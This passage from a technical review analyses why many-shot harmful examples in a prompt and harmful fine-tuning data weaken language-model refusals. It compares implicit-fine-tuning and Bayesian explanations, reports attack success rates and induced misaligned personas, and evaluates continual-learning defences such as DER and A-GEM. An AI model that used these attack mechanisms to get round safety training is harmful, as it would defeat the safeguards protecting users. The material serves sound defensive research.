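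θ_harm = θ₀ − α · Σ ∇L_i

The second comes from Dherin and colleagues, and rewrites the effect of each token in the prompt as a small change in an MLP weight matrix:

W_i = W_(i−1) + (W_(i−1) δ_i) a_iᵀ / ‖a_i‖²

Here δ_i is the difference token i makes to the attention output, and a_i is the attention output computed from the text after that token. The equation is correct, but, as Dherin and colleagues noted, it resembles a gradient step only algebraically. It doesn't contain the harmful loss L_i, so it can't show that reading the examples lowers that loss.

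The third equation is supposed to connect the harmful loss to the activations. Let Z(x; θ) be the activation for request x when the weights are θ and the prompt contains no examples. Chen and colleagues define a shifted activation Z* and then approximate the shift:

Z*(x; θ) := Z(x; θ − (η/N) · Σ ∇L_i)

Z*(x; θ) − Z(x; θ) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x; θ) · ∇L_i

The sign := means "equals by definition", and η is the learning rate of the supposed implicit step. The second line follows from the first by ordinary calculus if the step is small. But Z*(x; θ) is defined as the activation after a gradient step on the harmful examples, while the experiment measured the activation when the examples are in the prompt and the weights stay at θ. We can write this measured activation as Z(C, x; θ), where C stands for the examples. The argument requires Z(C, x; θ) to be close to Z*(x; θ), but Chen and colleagues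 don't derive this from attention or from their second equation. They calculate how a small amount of fine-tuning would move the activation, then assume that reading the examples moves it in the same way.

The third equation also does not explain why the drift grows. It averages over the examples, so 16 similar examples would shift the activation no further than one would, as in the flat column of the earlier one-weight table. Varied examples would make the shift more consistent across prompts, which would tighten the clusters in the plot without moving their centres.

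Replacing the average with a sum, as in the first equation, would make the drift grow. But nothing in the argument justifies using a sum, and with 16 examples the step would be 16 times as large, which makes the assumption of a small step less plausible. A sum of equal contributions may not fit the measurements either. Chen and colleagues call the drift nearly linear, but their example counts double each time, so if the clusters are evenly spaced, each additional example moves the activation less than the one before. In Dherin and colleagues' regression experiments, the implicit update from each new example also shrank towards zero as the prompt grew.

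Attack success rates over longer prompts are hard to reconcile with steady accumulation. In a test with 32 to 256 examples, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 22.0% to 39.5%. The example counts for these rates are uncertain, because the main results in the same work give 63.5% and 39.5% for 32 examples.

A fairly simple direct test would be to fine-tune copies of each model on the same 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples, present the request alone, and see whether its activation moves in the same direction and by a similar amount as it does when the examples are in the prompt. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison in their main text or appendix. They acknowledge that their approximation leaves out details of the architecture and of each model's safety training. Their theory motivates a defence, SafeEnd, which adds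 a refusal example to the prompt, but SafeEnd could work for reasons other than that theory.

They also cite *COLD-Steer* (2026), a method that estimates how training on a few examples would change a model and adjusts its activations to match. Its success shows that a calculated learning step can steer a model's behaviour. But the method supplies that step from outside, so this isn't evidence that attention produces one when the model reads examples.

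### What else could move the model

Adding examples also makes a prompt longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that a long context can itself weaken refusals, even when its content is harmless. This is hard to explain by learning alone, because harmless text contains no harmful replies for the model to learn from, although harmless question-and-answer pairs could still teach it to answer whatever comes next. Length could therefore explain part of the drift that Chen and colleagues observed. Repeating their measurement with harmless examples of the same length would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of learning.

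Harmful examples don't always produce harmful replies, either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode on, received 100 harmful medical exchanges written as though they were its own, followed by 240 new medical questions. It answered 194 of them, none harmfully, and ran out of tokens while reasoning about the other 46. When given 100 correct examples instead, it answered all 240 without a harmful reply.

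In the same work, fine-tuning on medical data also made the model run out of tokens. Copies trained on no harmful examples ran out at least once on 30% of the test prompts, and copies trained only on harmful examples did so on 40%, a difference too small to be conclusive. When the examples were in the prompt instead, harmful ones often had this effect and correct ones never did. The side effect therefore depended on whether the examples in the prompt were harmful, but with fine-tuning it came mostly from the training itself.

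The test covered only bad medical advice in a single model, and the 46 unfinished answers leave some doubt about what the model would have written. The result is still some evidence against the claim that reading 100 harmful examples amounts to training on them, because a gradient step towards those examples should have made harmful answers more likely. However, a small enough step could have done so without producing any harmful answers in 194 attempts.

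## Do harmful examples erase refusal training or outweigh it?

Most of the evidence suggests that harmful examples outweigh refusal training, although the simplest version of that idea is wrong in several details. In this view, a pretrained model can continue many kinds of text, including conversations in which an assistant answers anything. Refusal training lowers the probability the model assigns to being in that kind of conversation, and each harmful example raises it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives a similar summary of earlier work, in which alignment training selects a default Assistant persona from those a pretrained model can simulate.

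On both views, the harmful examples erase nothing the model has stored. The views differ on whether the examples push the model away from refusal, as training steps would, or change its running estimate of what kind of conversation it is in.

### Examples as evidence

Suppose there are only two kinds of conversation, one in which the assistant complies with harmful requests and one in which it refuses. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the first kind after n examples:

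odds after n examples = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^n

The prior odds are the odds of compliance before any examples. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an example is in a complying conversation than in a refusing one. Here, that ratio is the same for every example.

Suppose the prior odds of the complying conversation are one in a million, and each example doubles them. Twenty doublings multiply the odds by 1,048,576, so after 20 examples the two kinds of conversation are about equally likely. If further refusal training makes the prior odds a thousand times lower, only about 10 more examples are needed to offset it, because ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024. The table gives the probability of the complying conversation in both cases, and in a third case where each example multiplies the odds by only 1.41, the square root of 2.

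| Examples | Prior one in a million, odds double | Prior one in a billion, odds double | Prior one in a million, odds × 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.003% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 52% | 3% |
| 40 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 51% |

In general, the two kinds of conversation become equally likely after log(1/prior odds) / log(likelihood ratio) examples. Halving the evidence per example, measured by the log likelihood ratio, therefore doubles the number of examples needed, while halving the prior odds adds only a fixed number. The prior roughly corresponds to the intercept in the power law for many-shot prompts, and the evidence per example to the slope. However, the power law is a straight line on log-log axes, while constant evidence per example gives a curve, because resistance falls by a fixed amount with each example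 until the odds are nearly even.

### What does refusal training change?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used Bayes' rule to derive a formula that they could fit to real models. It predicts the probability of the next example after n examples of the same kind:

P(next) = [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn)]

For a hostile context, ρ₊ is the prior probability of the complying conversation, and ρ₋ is the prior probability of the alternative. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a harmful reply like those in the examples under the complying conversation and the alternative, respectively. The overall probability of such a reply is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by how probable each conversation is after the examples.

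K measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. Suppose P₊ is 0.8 and P₋ is 0.0008, so that a harmful reply is a thousand times more likely in the complying conversation. If K were 1, two examples would raise prior odds of one in a million to even odds. If K is 0.1, each example roughly doubles the odds, since 1,000^0.1 is about 2, and it takes ten examples to have the effect of one at K = 1.

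The prediction approaches P₊ as n grows, however low the prior is. Refusal training could lower ρ₊, which would delay the change, or lower K, which would slow it. It could also lower P₊. In that case the model would have partly lost the ability to produce harmful replies, and no number of examples would fully restore that ability.

To test which of these happens, Arora and colleagues first trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on an artificial language. Five random processes, each with its own statistical patterns, generated equal shares of the text, so the fitted priors should have been roughly equal. They were, which is some evidence that the formula's terms represent what they are supposed to. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of every curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law.

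They then fine-tuned the models to favour one process over the other four. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on examples of the desired output, changed the priors sharply but mostly preserved the models' knowledge of each process. More SFT also suppressed their knowledge of the disfavoured processes. Bigger models needed more training before their priors shifted. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Besides changing the prior, it lowered the probabilities the models gave to correct continuations of every process, including the favoured one, and all the formulas fitted worse as training went on.

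Arora and colleagues next tested the formulas on seven released models from the Gemma and Llama families, with one billion to 405 billion parameters. They filled the prompts with examples from reasoning tests, personality questionnaires and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The Bayesian formula fitted about as well as the others, with an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law. Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant.

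Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with the Instruct version, which has had safety training. Instruct had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the probability of the unsafe task still rose to its maximum. They conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of the task, perhaps because it uses much less computing power than pretraining.

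That conclusion depends on the formula. Nobody observes a prior or an efficiency directly, and another formula that fits equally well could divide the same curve into different parts. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it. The conclusion also rests on one comparison between two versions of one model, and the toy experiments had already shown that heavier fine-tuning, or a different method, can change more than the prior.

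There is also direct evidence that the Bayesian account is at best an approximation. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more observation. Otherwise it could improve its prediction now without seeing anything new. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found violations of this property in three experiments, and also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires.

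### How quickly does the evidence add up?

The worked example assumes that the hundredth harmful example is as informative as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, dropped that assumption. Their formula for the log-odds of a persona after N examples is

log-odds = b + a·m + γ · N^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, and γ and α set how fast evidence accumulates. When α is between 0 and 1, each example adds less evidence than the one before. The term a·m represents the effect of activation steering, in which the experimenter adds a fixed vector to the model's activations with strength m.

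Lowering the prior has a larger effect under this formula. Suppose evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, and 20 examples again cancel prior odds of one in a million. Odds of one in a billion have a logarithm 1.5 times as large, so cancelling them takes 1.5² × 20 = 45 examples. The thousandfold reduction now adds 25 to the number of examples needed, instead of 10.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a psychopathic, narcissistic or otherwise unwelcome persona. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Steering against the persona moved the whole curve to the right, as a change in the prior should, so the model needed more examples to reach the same point. With very strong steering, the pattern no longer held and the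 answers approached chance.

The good fit is weaker support for Bayes' rule than it seems, because Bayes' rule doesn't require a power of N. Bigelow and colleagues chose one because earlier measurements had followed power laws. The experiment does support the claim that the effects of examples and of a fixed push on the activations add on a log-odds scale.

This gives another interpretation of the activation drift that Chen and colleagues attributed to implicit fine-tuning. In Bigelow and colleagues' account, the model's internal state moves towards the persona with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling moves it about equally far. That movement would produce the same orderly row of clusters without any harmful gradient.

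Newer models show diminishing returns too. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-conversation account to models that accept both images and text. With text examples, GPT-5.4's rate of harmful replies rose from 10.8% with no examples to 29.2% with four and 46.9% with twelve. The odds grew 3.4-fold over the first four examples but only 2.1-fold over the next eight. Under the paper's constant-evidence formula, each example would multiply the odds by the same factor. The examples also contained adversarial alterations, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the examples themselves. Averaging over requests with different priors would also flatten the curve.

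### Can a prompt bring back what fine-tuning changed?

If fine-tuning only makes a behaviour less likely, the mechanisms behind it should remain in the model, where a prompt can activate them. *Representational de-collapse*, an ICLR 2026 study, looked for signs of this in a simple task where examples in the prompt progressively override what the model learned in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had collapsed the model's internal representations, leaving little beyond the differences between task labels. The examples reversed this collapse and restored rich representations like those the model had before fine-tuning.

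Since the weights stayed the same, the fine-tuned network must still have been able to compute those richer representations. Confavreux and colleagues likewise found that prompting preserves differences between inputs that fine-tuning removes. The implication for refusals is less clear. If the examples return the model to something like its earlier state, they push it toward compliance and also undo part of what fine-tuning did to the representations while they are in the prompt.

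The overriding effect grew with model size. Anil and colleagues saw steeper slopes in larger models, and Bigelow and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after far fewer examples than the smaller models. Scale alone therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

In the LessWrong post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used fine-tuning to install a bad persona and the prompt to remove it. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 individually harmless facts about Hitler's life, written as first-person answers. The model began to identify as Hitler and to give less acceptable answers to unrelated questions. They then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt, such as an explanation that an AI has no body and so wears no glasses, and measured how much of the lost alignment score this restored.

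After two passes over the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the counter-evidence recovered about 68% of the loss in alignment. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the counter-evidence recovered about 14% of the loss. The later persona might have become less responsive to evidence, but a stronger prior could explain the difference by itself. The natural log-odds are 0.9 for 71% and 4.6 for 99%. A prompt that lowers both log-odds by 3 would reduce 71% to 11%, but 99% only to 83%.

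By analogy, longer refusal training should resist a hostile context for longer. The experiment doesn't show that five passes made the persona immune, since more counter-evidence might have overcome it.

Counter-evidence also had to match the context. In another version of the experiment, Berczi and colleagues trained the persona to appear only when a question carried a certain tag. Assistant answers with the same tag cut the persona's rate from 60% to zero, while with untagged answers it rose to 72%. With about 100 answers per condition, that small rise could be chance, but the untagged answers clearly didn't lower the rate. A model can apparently keep separate estimates for different kinds of context, so refusals shown in one format may not protect the model in another.

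Prompting alone could also produce the persona. Six facts in the prompt were enough for Llama 3.3 70B to identify as Hitler half the time. But up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had essentially no effect, even though they came from an earlier study of how narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly. This favours the idea that a prompt selects from personas already in the model, because Hitler, unlike a list of birds, is a coherent character in the pretraining data.

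Berczi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and prompting add to the same log-odds, but their replies to comments make that less certain. When one reader reported that Llama often treated the facts as a puzzle about someone else, the researchers replied that prompted personas are largely role-play, while their early experiments suggest that fine-tuned personas go deeper. A harmful answer given in role is still harmful, but a method that works against one kind of persona may not work against the other.

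### Harmless and harmful examples together

A model could learn from a hostile context either that the assistant answers everything or that it answers harmful requests. To distinguish these, Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed examples of an assistant answering harmful requests with examples of it answering harmless ones. They presented up to 128 examples as earlier turns of a conversation, followed by one of 1,404 harmful requests, and used a classifier to detect refusals.

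Compliance rose in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B as harmful examples replaced harmless ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compliance barely changed, though the small changes were statistically significant when there were many examples. These results count against the idea that only the number of compliant replies matters. They also count against the idea that models in hostile contexts merely continue a pattern of compliant replies, since harmless examples supply that pattern equally well.

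The results held when the harmless requests resembled harmful ones and when they were rewrites of the harmful requests with similar wording. For the three susceptible models, the effect depended on whether the assistant had answered something harmful, not on the topic or style.

Dai and Patel next held the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones. They fitted a regression that predicts the log-odds of compliance from log(count + 1) for each type of example. The table's third column is calculated from their coefficients. The last column compares two arrangements of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples.

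| Model | Compliance with no examples | Effect of 31 harmless examples on the odds of compliance | Rise when harmful examples come last instead of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | × 1.12 | 2 points at most |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | × 0.96 (not significant) | about 13 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | × 0.50 | 35 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | × 0.54 | about 19 points |

In Gemma and Llama, then, harmless examples acted as evidence for the ordinary assistant, although none of them contained a refusal. When 16 of 64 examples were harmful, Llama complied 10.5 points less often than with no examples. That is hard to explain if every compliant reply moves the model away from refusal.

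The order results are harder to explain with the Bayesian account. In the formulas above, evidence is a sum, so the order of the examples shouldn't matter. Yet all three susceptible models complied most when the harmful examples came last. Putting them in the middle had about the same effect as putting them first, so compliance depended on which examples were near the final request.

This resembles catastrophic forgetting, where the latest training dominates. But a learner that predicts conversations will change direction would also give recent turns more weight, and attention may favour nearby text. The effect also depended on the mixture. When three quarters of the examples were harmful, Gemma complied slightly more often if the two kinds were interleaved (72.5%) than if the harmful ones came last (68.3%).

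Dai and Patel used OLMo's public checkpoints from successive stages of training to see when the response to harmless examples changed. After SFT, harmless examples made harmful compliance more likely. In their regression, 31 such examples raised the odds by about 37%. The effect was no longer detectable after DPO or after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which lowered compliance overall. Training had therefore changed what the model inferred from harmless compliance, as well as its prior. With only one series of checkpoints, we can't tell whether DPO itself or its training data made the difference.

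GPT-OSS-20B is even harder to reconcile with the claim that safety training only lowers the prior. Without examples, it complied with about one in ten harmful requests, so its prior was not especially low. The model could have been certain to answer those requests and had a tiny prior for the rest, but that prior would have to be below one in 10^38 to withstand 128 examples that each doubled the odds. It is more plausible that harmful examples carry very little evidence for this model. Dai and Patel suspect that its safety training included many-shot prompts like these.

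They also checked whether a model that refuses is still learning from its prompt. When every example reply began with "Answer:", Llama began 86.9% of its refusals the same way, so it had learned the format even though it refused. When the examples used a more cooperative opening, Gemma copied it in 52.1% of its compliant replies but only 0.1% of its refusals. Llama, at least, can refuse while still learning from examples, so a defence might weaken the effect of harmful examples without stopping the model from learning other things from its prompt.

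### Safety against following the context

Another explanation is that the model has two competing objectives, to behave safely and to follow its context, and that examples strengthen the second. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* by giving models examples of misaligned behaviour in one narrow area, then asking harmless, unrelated questions. After 16 examples, models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families gave misaligned answers between 1% and 24% of the time, and in some cases two examples were enough to produce such answers. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent misaligned answers.

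The rate fell when the researchers told the models to prioritise safety and rose when they told the models to prioritise following the context. This suggests that the examples compete with safety training rather than erase it, since erasure would have left little for a short instruction to reactivate.

This test doesn't distinguish between competing objectives and competing guesses about the conversation, because an instruction to put safety first is also evidence that the assistant in this conversation is a safe one. A better test would use an instruction and a set of safe examples that have equal effects on ordinary prompts, then check whether the instruction holds up better as harmful examples accumulate. The Bayesian account predicts no difference if the two carry equal evidence.

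### Which protections still make sense if nothing is forgotten?

Weight penalties and similar methods restrict how training changes a model's weights. Harmful examples in a prompt leave the weights that produce refusals intact, so the original reason for using these methods doesn't apply. The methods could still protect refusals when someone fine-tunes the model.

The case for repeating ordinary refusal training is weaker, because it mainly lowers the model's prior odds of complying with a harmful request. For those odds to be no better than even after 1,000 examples that each double them, they would have to start at about one in 10^301. If evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, as in the second calculation, they would still have to start at one in 10^42. Neither seems achievable for models that answer 10% to 34% of harmful requests without any examples.

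Replaying stored refusals still makes sense in a prompt, but for a different reason. During fine-tuning, they supply gradients that maintain the model's ability to refuse. In a prompt, they are evidence for refusing and only need to outweigh the harmful examples. The tagged personas and the order effects suggest that the stored refusals should resemble the conversation they are meant to protect and appear near the final request. They may also make the model refuse harmless requests, since they are evidence for refusing in general.

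The account best supports training that changes what harmful examples predict. If a model often sees hostile contexts in training and the correct reply is always a refusal, a run of harmful answers stops predicting another one. Each example would then give less evidence that the next answer will be harmful, which is what a gentler slope requires, and the GPT-OSS-20B results suggest that this is possible. This training must leave the model able to learn from harmless examples, and it may not work in hostile contexts unlike those it used.

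Removing the harmful ability also still makes sense, because a prompt can't elicit behaviour that the model is unable to produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites earlier work that describes safety fine-tuning as often a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. It contrasts this with filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on biological-threat material. However, that test involved changes to the weights, and a long prompt could supply some of the missing knowledge. Filtering also suits specialised technical knowledge better than deception or abuse, which a model can hardly avoid learning about from ordinary text.

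## Which methods against forgetting protect refusals during fine-tuning?

Refusals survive fine-tuning best when the trainer saves some examples of refusals and reuses them during the new training. The main evidence is *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), which tested six continual learning methods on language models. Dark experience replay (DER) protected refusals best of the six when some of the new training data was harmful.

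In their setting, a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tunes it on data that a customer uploads. Refusing is the old task, and whatever the customer wants is the new one. The company controls the training program but can't be sure what the data contain.

Let θ_safe be the weights after refusal training and L_user the loss on the customer's data. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from θ_safe and lowers only L_user. The six methods also protect refusals, by modifying the loss, the gradient or the finished weights.

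### Methods that store no refusals

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to the old task:

L(θ) = L_user(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_safe,i)²

F_i is the importance of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and compares the penalty to springs that hold the weights near their old values, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. The paper derives the penalty from Bayes' rule by representing the old task's evidence about each weight as a bell curve centered on the weight's old value. The curve is narrow if the old task depends heavily on that weight. The negative logarithm of a bell curve gives a squared penalty. To find F_i, the trainer runs the model on old data and averages the square of the gradient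 for weight i. Near a minimum, this average equals the second derivative of the loss. The trainer needs refusal data for this calculation but can discard it afterwards.

In a simple example, a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The loss is a² on the old task and (a + b − 2)² on the new one. Ordinary training moves both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), where the old loss has risen from 0 to 1. The second derivative of the old loss is 2 for a and 0 for b, so EWC holds a in place and leaves b free. Training then stops at (0, 2), where both losses are zero.

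EWC works here because a solution to both tasks exists. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect one to exist near the old weights in a large network, since many settings of the weights give equally good performance on a task. But if the customer's data include harmful requests with compliant replies, the two tasks contradict each other, and EWC can only reach a compromise. In the earlier one-weight example, where the old loss is (w − 1)² and the new loss is (w + 1)², the weight ends at 0 if λ is 1 and at 0.5 if λ is 3.

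Learning without forgetting (LwF) restricts what the model computes and lets the weights move freely:

L(θ) = L_user(θ) + β · average of ‖h_θ(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

Here h is the model's last hidden state, the vector from which it calculates the next token, and the average covers the customer's prompts. The original LwF matched predictions, but Alssum and colleagues matched hidden states. The trainer needs a copy of the safety-trained model but no examples of refusals. However, the method compares the two models only on the customer's prompts. If those are all maths problems, refusals survive only if preserving how the model handles maths also preserves how it handles harmful requests. If the prompts include harmful requests, the second term pulls the model back towards refusing them while the first trains it to answer.

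MagMax repairs the weights after fine-tuning. Let θ_0 be the weights before refusal training. For each weight, the trainer calculates two changes from θ_0, one after refusal training and one after the customer's training:

Δ_safe = θ_safe − θ_0 and Δ_user = θ_user − θ_0

For each weight, MagMax compares the changes from θ_0 after refusal training and after the customer's training. It keeps the change that is larger in absolute value, multiplies it by a scaling factor and adds it to θ_0. Suppose refusal training raised a weight by 0.5 and the customer's training pulled it back to 0.2 above its original value. With a scaling factor of 1, MagMax restores the 0.5 increase. But if the customer's training had pushed the weight to 0.6 below its original value, MagMax would keep the −0.6, because that change is larger. It therefore undoes partial erosion of refusal training, but not a reversal larger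 than the original change. It needs only the original weights, the weights after refusal training and the weights after the customer's training.

### Methods that use stored refusals

Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) uses stored examples to check whether each training step would harm old tasks. It simplifies the method in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), which checks every old task separately and has to solve an optimisation problem whenever a step would harm one of them. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) replaced the separate checks with one check on the average loss across old tasks.

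Let g_user be the gradient on the customer's data and g_safe the gradient on a random batch of stored refusals. If their dot product is zero or positive, A-GEM leaves the step alone. If it is negative, the step would make refusals worse, and A-GEM removes the harmful part:

g_new = g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / (g_safe · g_safe)] · g_safe

Take g_user = (1, −2) and g_safe = (0, 1). Their dot product is 1 × 0 + (−2) × 1 = −2, so the two conflict. The dot product of g_safe with itself is 1, which gives

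g_new = (1, −2) − (−2/1) · (0, 1) = (1, −2) + (0, 2) = (1, 0)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would have moved the weights by (−0.1, 0.2) and raised the loss on refusals by about 0.2. The new step moves them by (−0.1, 0), and the estimated change in that loss is zero. The protection also slows the customer's training, because the loss on the customer's data now falls by about 0.1 instead of 0.5.

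That estimate of zero holds only to first order, because it treats the loss as a straight line. Suppose the loss on refusals is 1 + b + a² near the current weights of (0, 0). Its gradient there is (0, 1), as in the example. The projected step moves a to −0.1, and the loss rises from 1 to 1.01. A-GEM recalculates the gradients before the next step, which limits the damage, but small increases can add up over thousands of steps. Alssum and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write that the projection formally keeps the loss on stored refusals from rising. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato state that their version assumes small steps and stored examples that represent the old task well. A-GEM also protects only the average loss on stored refusals, so some refusals can weaken while others get stronger.

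DER trains on the stored refusals directly. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, combined replay with distillation, by storing old examples together with the network's own outputs on them. In the version for refusals, the loss is

L(θ) = L_user(θ) + λ · average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

The average is over stored harmful requests. f_θ(x) is the current model's logits, its scores for every possible token before softmax turns them into probabilities, and z is the safety-trained model's logits for the same text. A written refusal shows only which token came next, while the logits also show how likely every other token was, including those that would start a compliant answer. The trainer needs stored requests and refusals, plus the safety-trained model's logits for them.

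Refresh learning mixes stored refusals into the customer's data and adds an unlearning step before each ordinary one:

θ_new = θ + γ · F⁻¹ · ∇L(θ) + noise

The plus sign means this step raises the loss on the current batch. F is the importance measure from EWC, and dividing by it makes the weights that matter least to refusals move furthest. An ordinary step then relearns the batch. The idea is that networks can memorise old tasks too rigidly, and that changing the unimportant weights helps them generalise. The method needs stored refusals and an estimate of F.

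### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Alssum and colleagues first trained LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, small open models from 2023 and 2024, to refuse harmful requests. The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests with detailed refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. They then fine-tuned the models on one of three tasks: 5,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, 5,000 film-review sentences from SST2 or 10,000 Python exercises. The methods that replay refusals used 250 refusals for each of the first two tasks and 500 for the third, equal to 5% of the task's data. All fine-tuning used LoRA and made three passes over the data.

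The attack success rate is an average over three sets of harmful requests, and another model, Llama Guard 3, judges the replies. The table gives the results, in percent, for LLaMA2-7B after training on harmless data.

| Method | Maths: attack success | Maths: correct | Sentiment: attack success | Sentiment: correct | Code: attack success | Code: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
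| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

After ordinary training on maths problems, the model complied with two thirds of harmful requests, although the training data contained nothing harmful. All three methods that use stored refusals kept this rate below 2% on every task. EWC protected refusals worst on maths, and on code it reduced the model's correct answers by more than half. Its penalty seems to have been too weak for maths and too strong for code, so a different λ for each task might have helped. Like EWC, LwF stores no refusals, but it did much better, so keeping the model's internal states similar appears to protect refusals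 more reliably than holding individual weights in place.

Accuracy usually fell only slightly. With DER, maths accuracy fell from 24.8% to 22.0%, a difference of 14 of the 500 test problems, which could be chance. With refresh learning, sentiment accuracy fell from 95.4% to 87.3% on 1,000 sentences, a drop too large to be chance.

### Fine-tuning on partly harmful data

The researchers then replaced 10% of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. They dropped EWC, MagMax and refresh learning, and added existing defences, including Lisa, which also uses safety data during fine-tuning. For maths, they also tested the three most promising methods with harmful shares of 20% and 30%. The table gives attack success rates for LLaMA2-7B on maths, in percent.

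| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary fine-tuning | A-GEM | LwF | DER | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 76.7 | 16.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 83.3 | not tested | 55.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 30% | 84.8 | not tested | 59.9 | 4.8 | 7.1 |

A-GEM went from nearly perfect protection to 16.6% at the first increase. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients. That explanation is incomplete, because A-GEM's projection removes the part of the gradient that conflicts with the average safety gradient. If the customer's gradient directly opposed the safety gradient, say (0, −2) against (0, 1), A-GEM would reduce the step to zero. The harmful examples probably still have an effect because their gradients also have parts that don't oppose the average safety gradient. Following those parts can weaken refusals through curvature or on requests unlike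 the stored ones.

LwF appeared unaffected with 10% harmful data and failed at 20%, but the 10% result is doubtful. At 10%, its attack success rates on the three tasks (2.7, 2.1 and 4.3) and its maths and sentiment accuracies are identical to those in the main results for harmless data. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce five identical figures, so one set of results may have been reported twice. If so, LwF might already have been failing at 10%.

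DER's rate rose slowly and stayed below 5%, even with 1,500 harmful examples against 250 stored refusals. In another test with 500 harmful examples, cutting the stored refusals from 250 to 50 raised its rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. So a few refusals can counter many more harmful examples, at least when the model trains on them repeatedly.

DER's stored logits seem to help. SafeInstr, an existing defence, mixes ordinary safety examples into the training data without storing logits. With 10% harmful data, SafeInstr's attack success rates were 5.8% on maths, 6.4% on sentiment and 7.2% on code, compared with 2.3%, 5.9% and 1.7% for DER. Lisa was slightly safer than DER on maths and code but less accurate on both.

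DER also protected the other two models. In fine-tuning on maths, presumably with the default 10% of harmful data, it reduced attack success from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma, with little or no loss of accuracy. LwF did less well for Mistral, where attack success was 12.5% and maths accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.6%.

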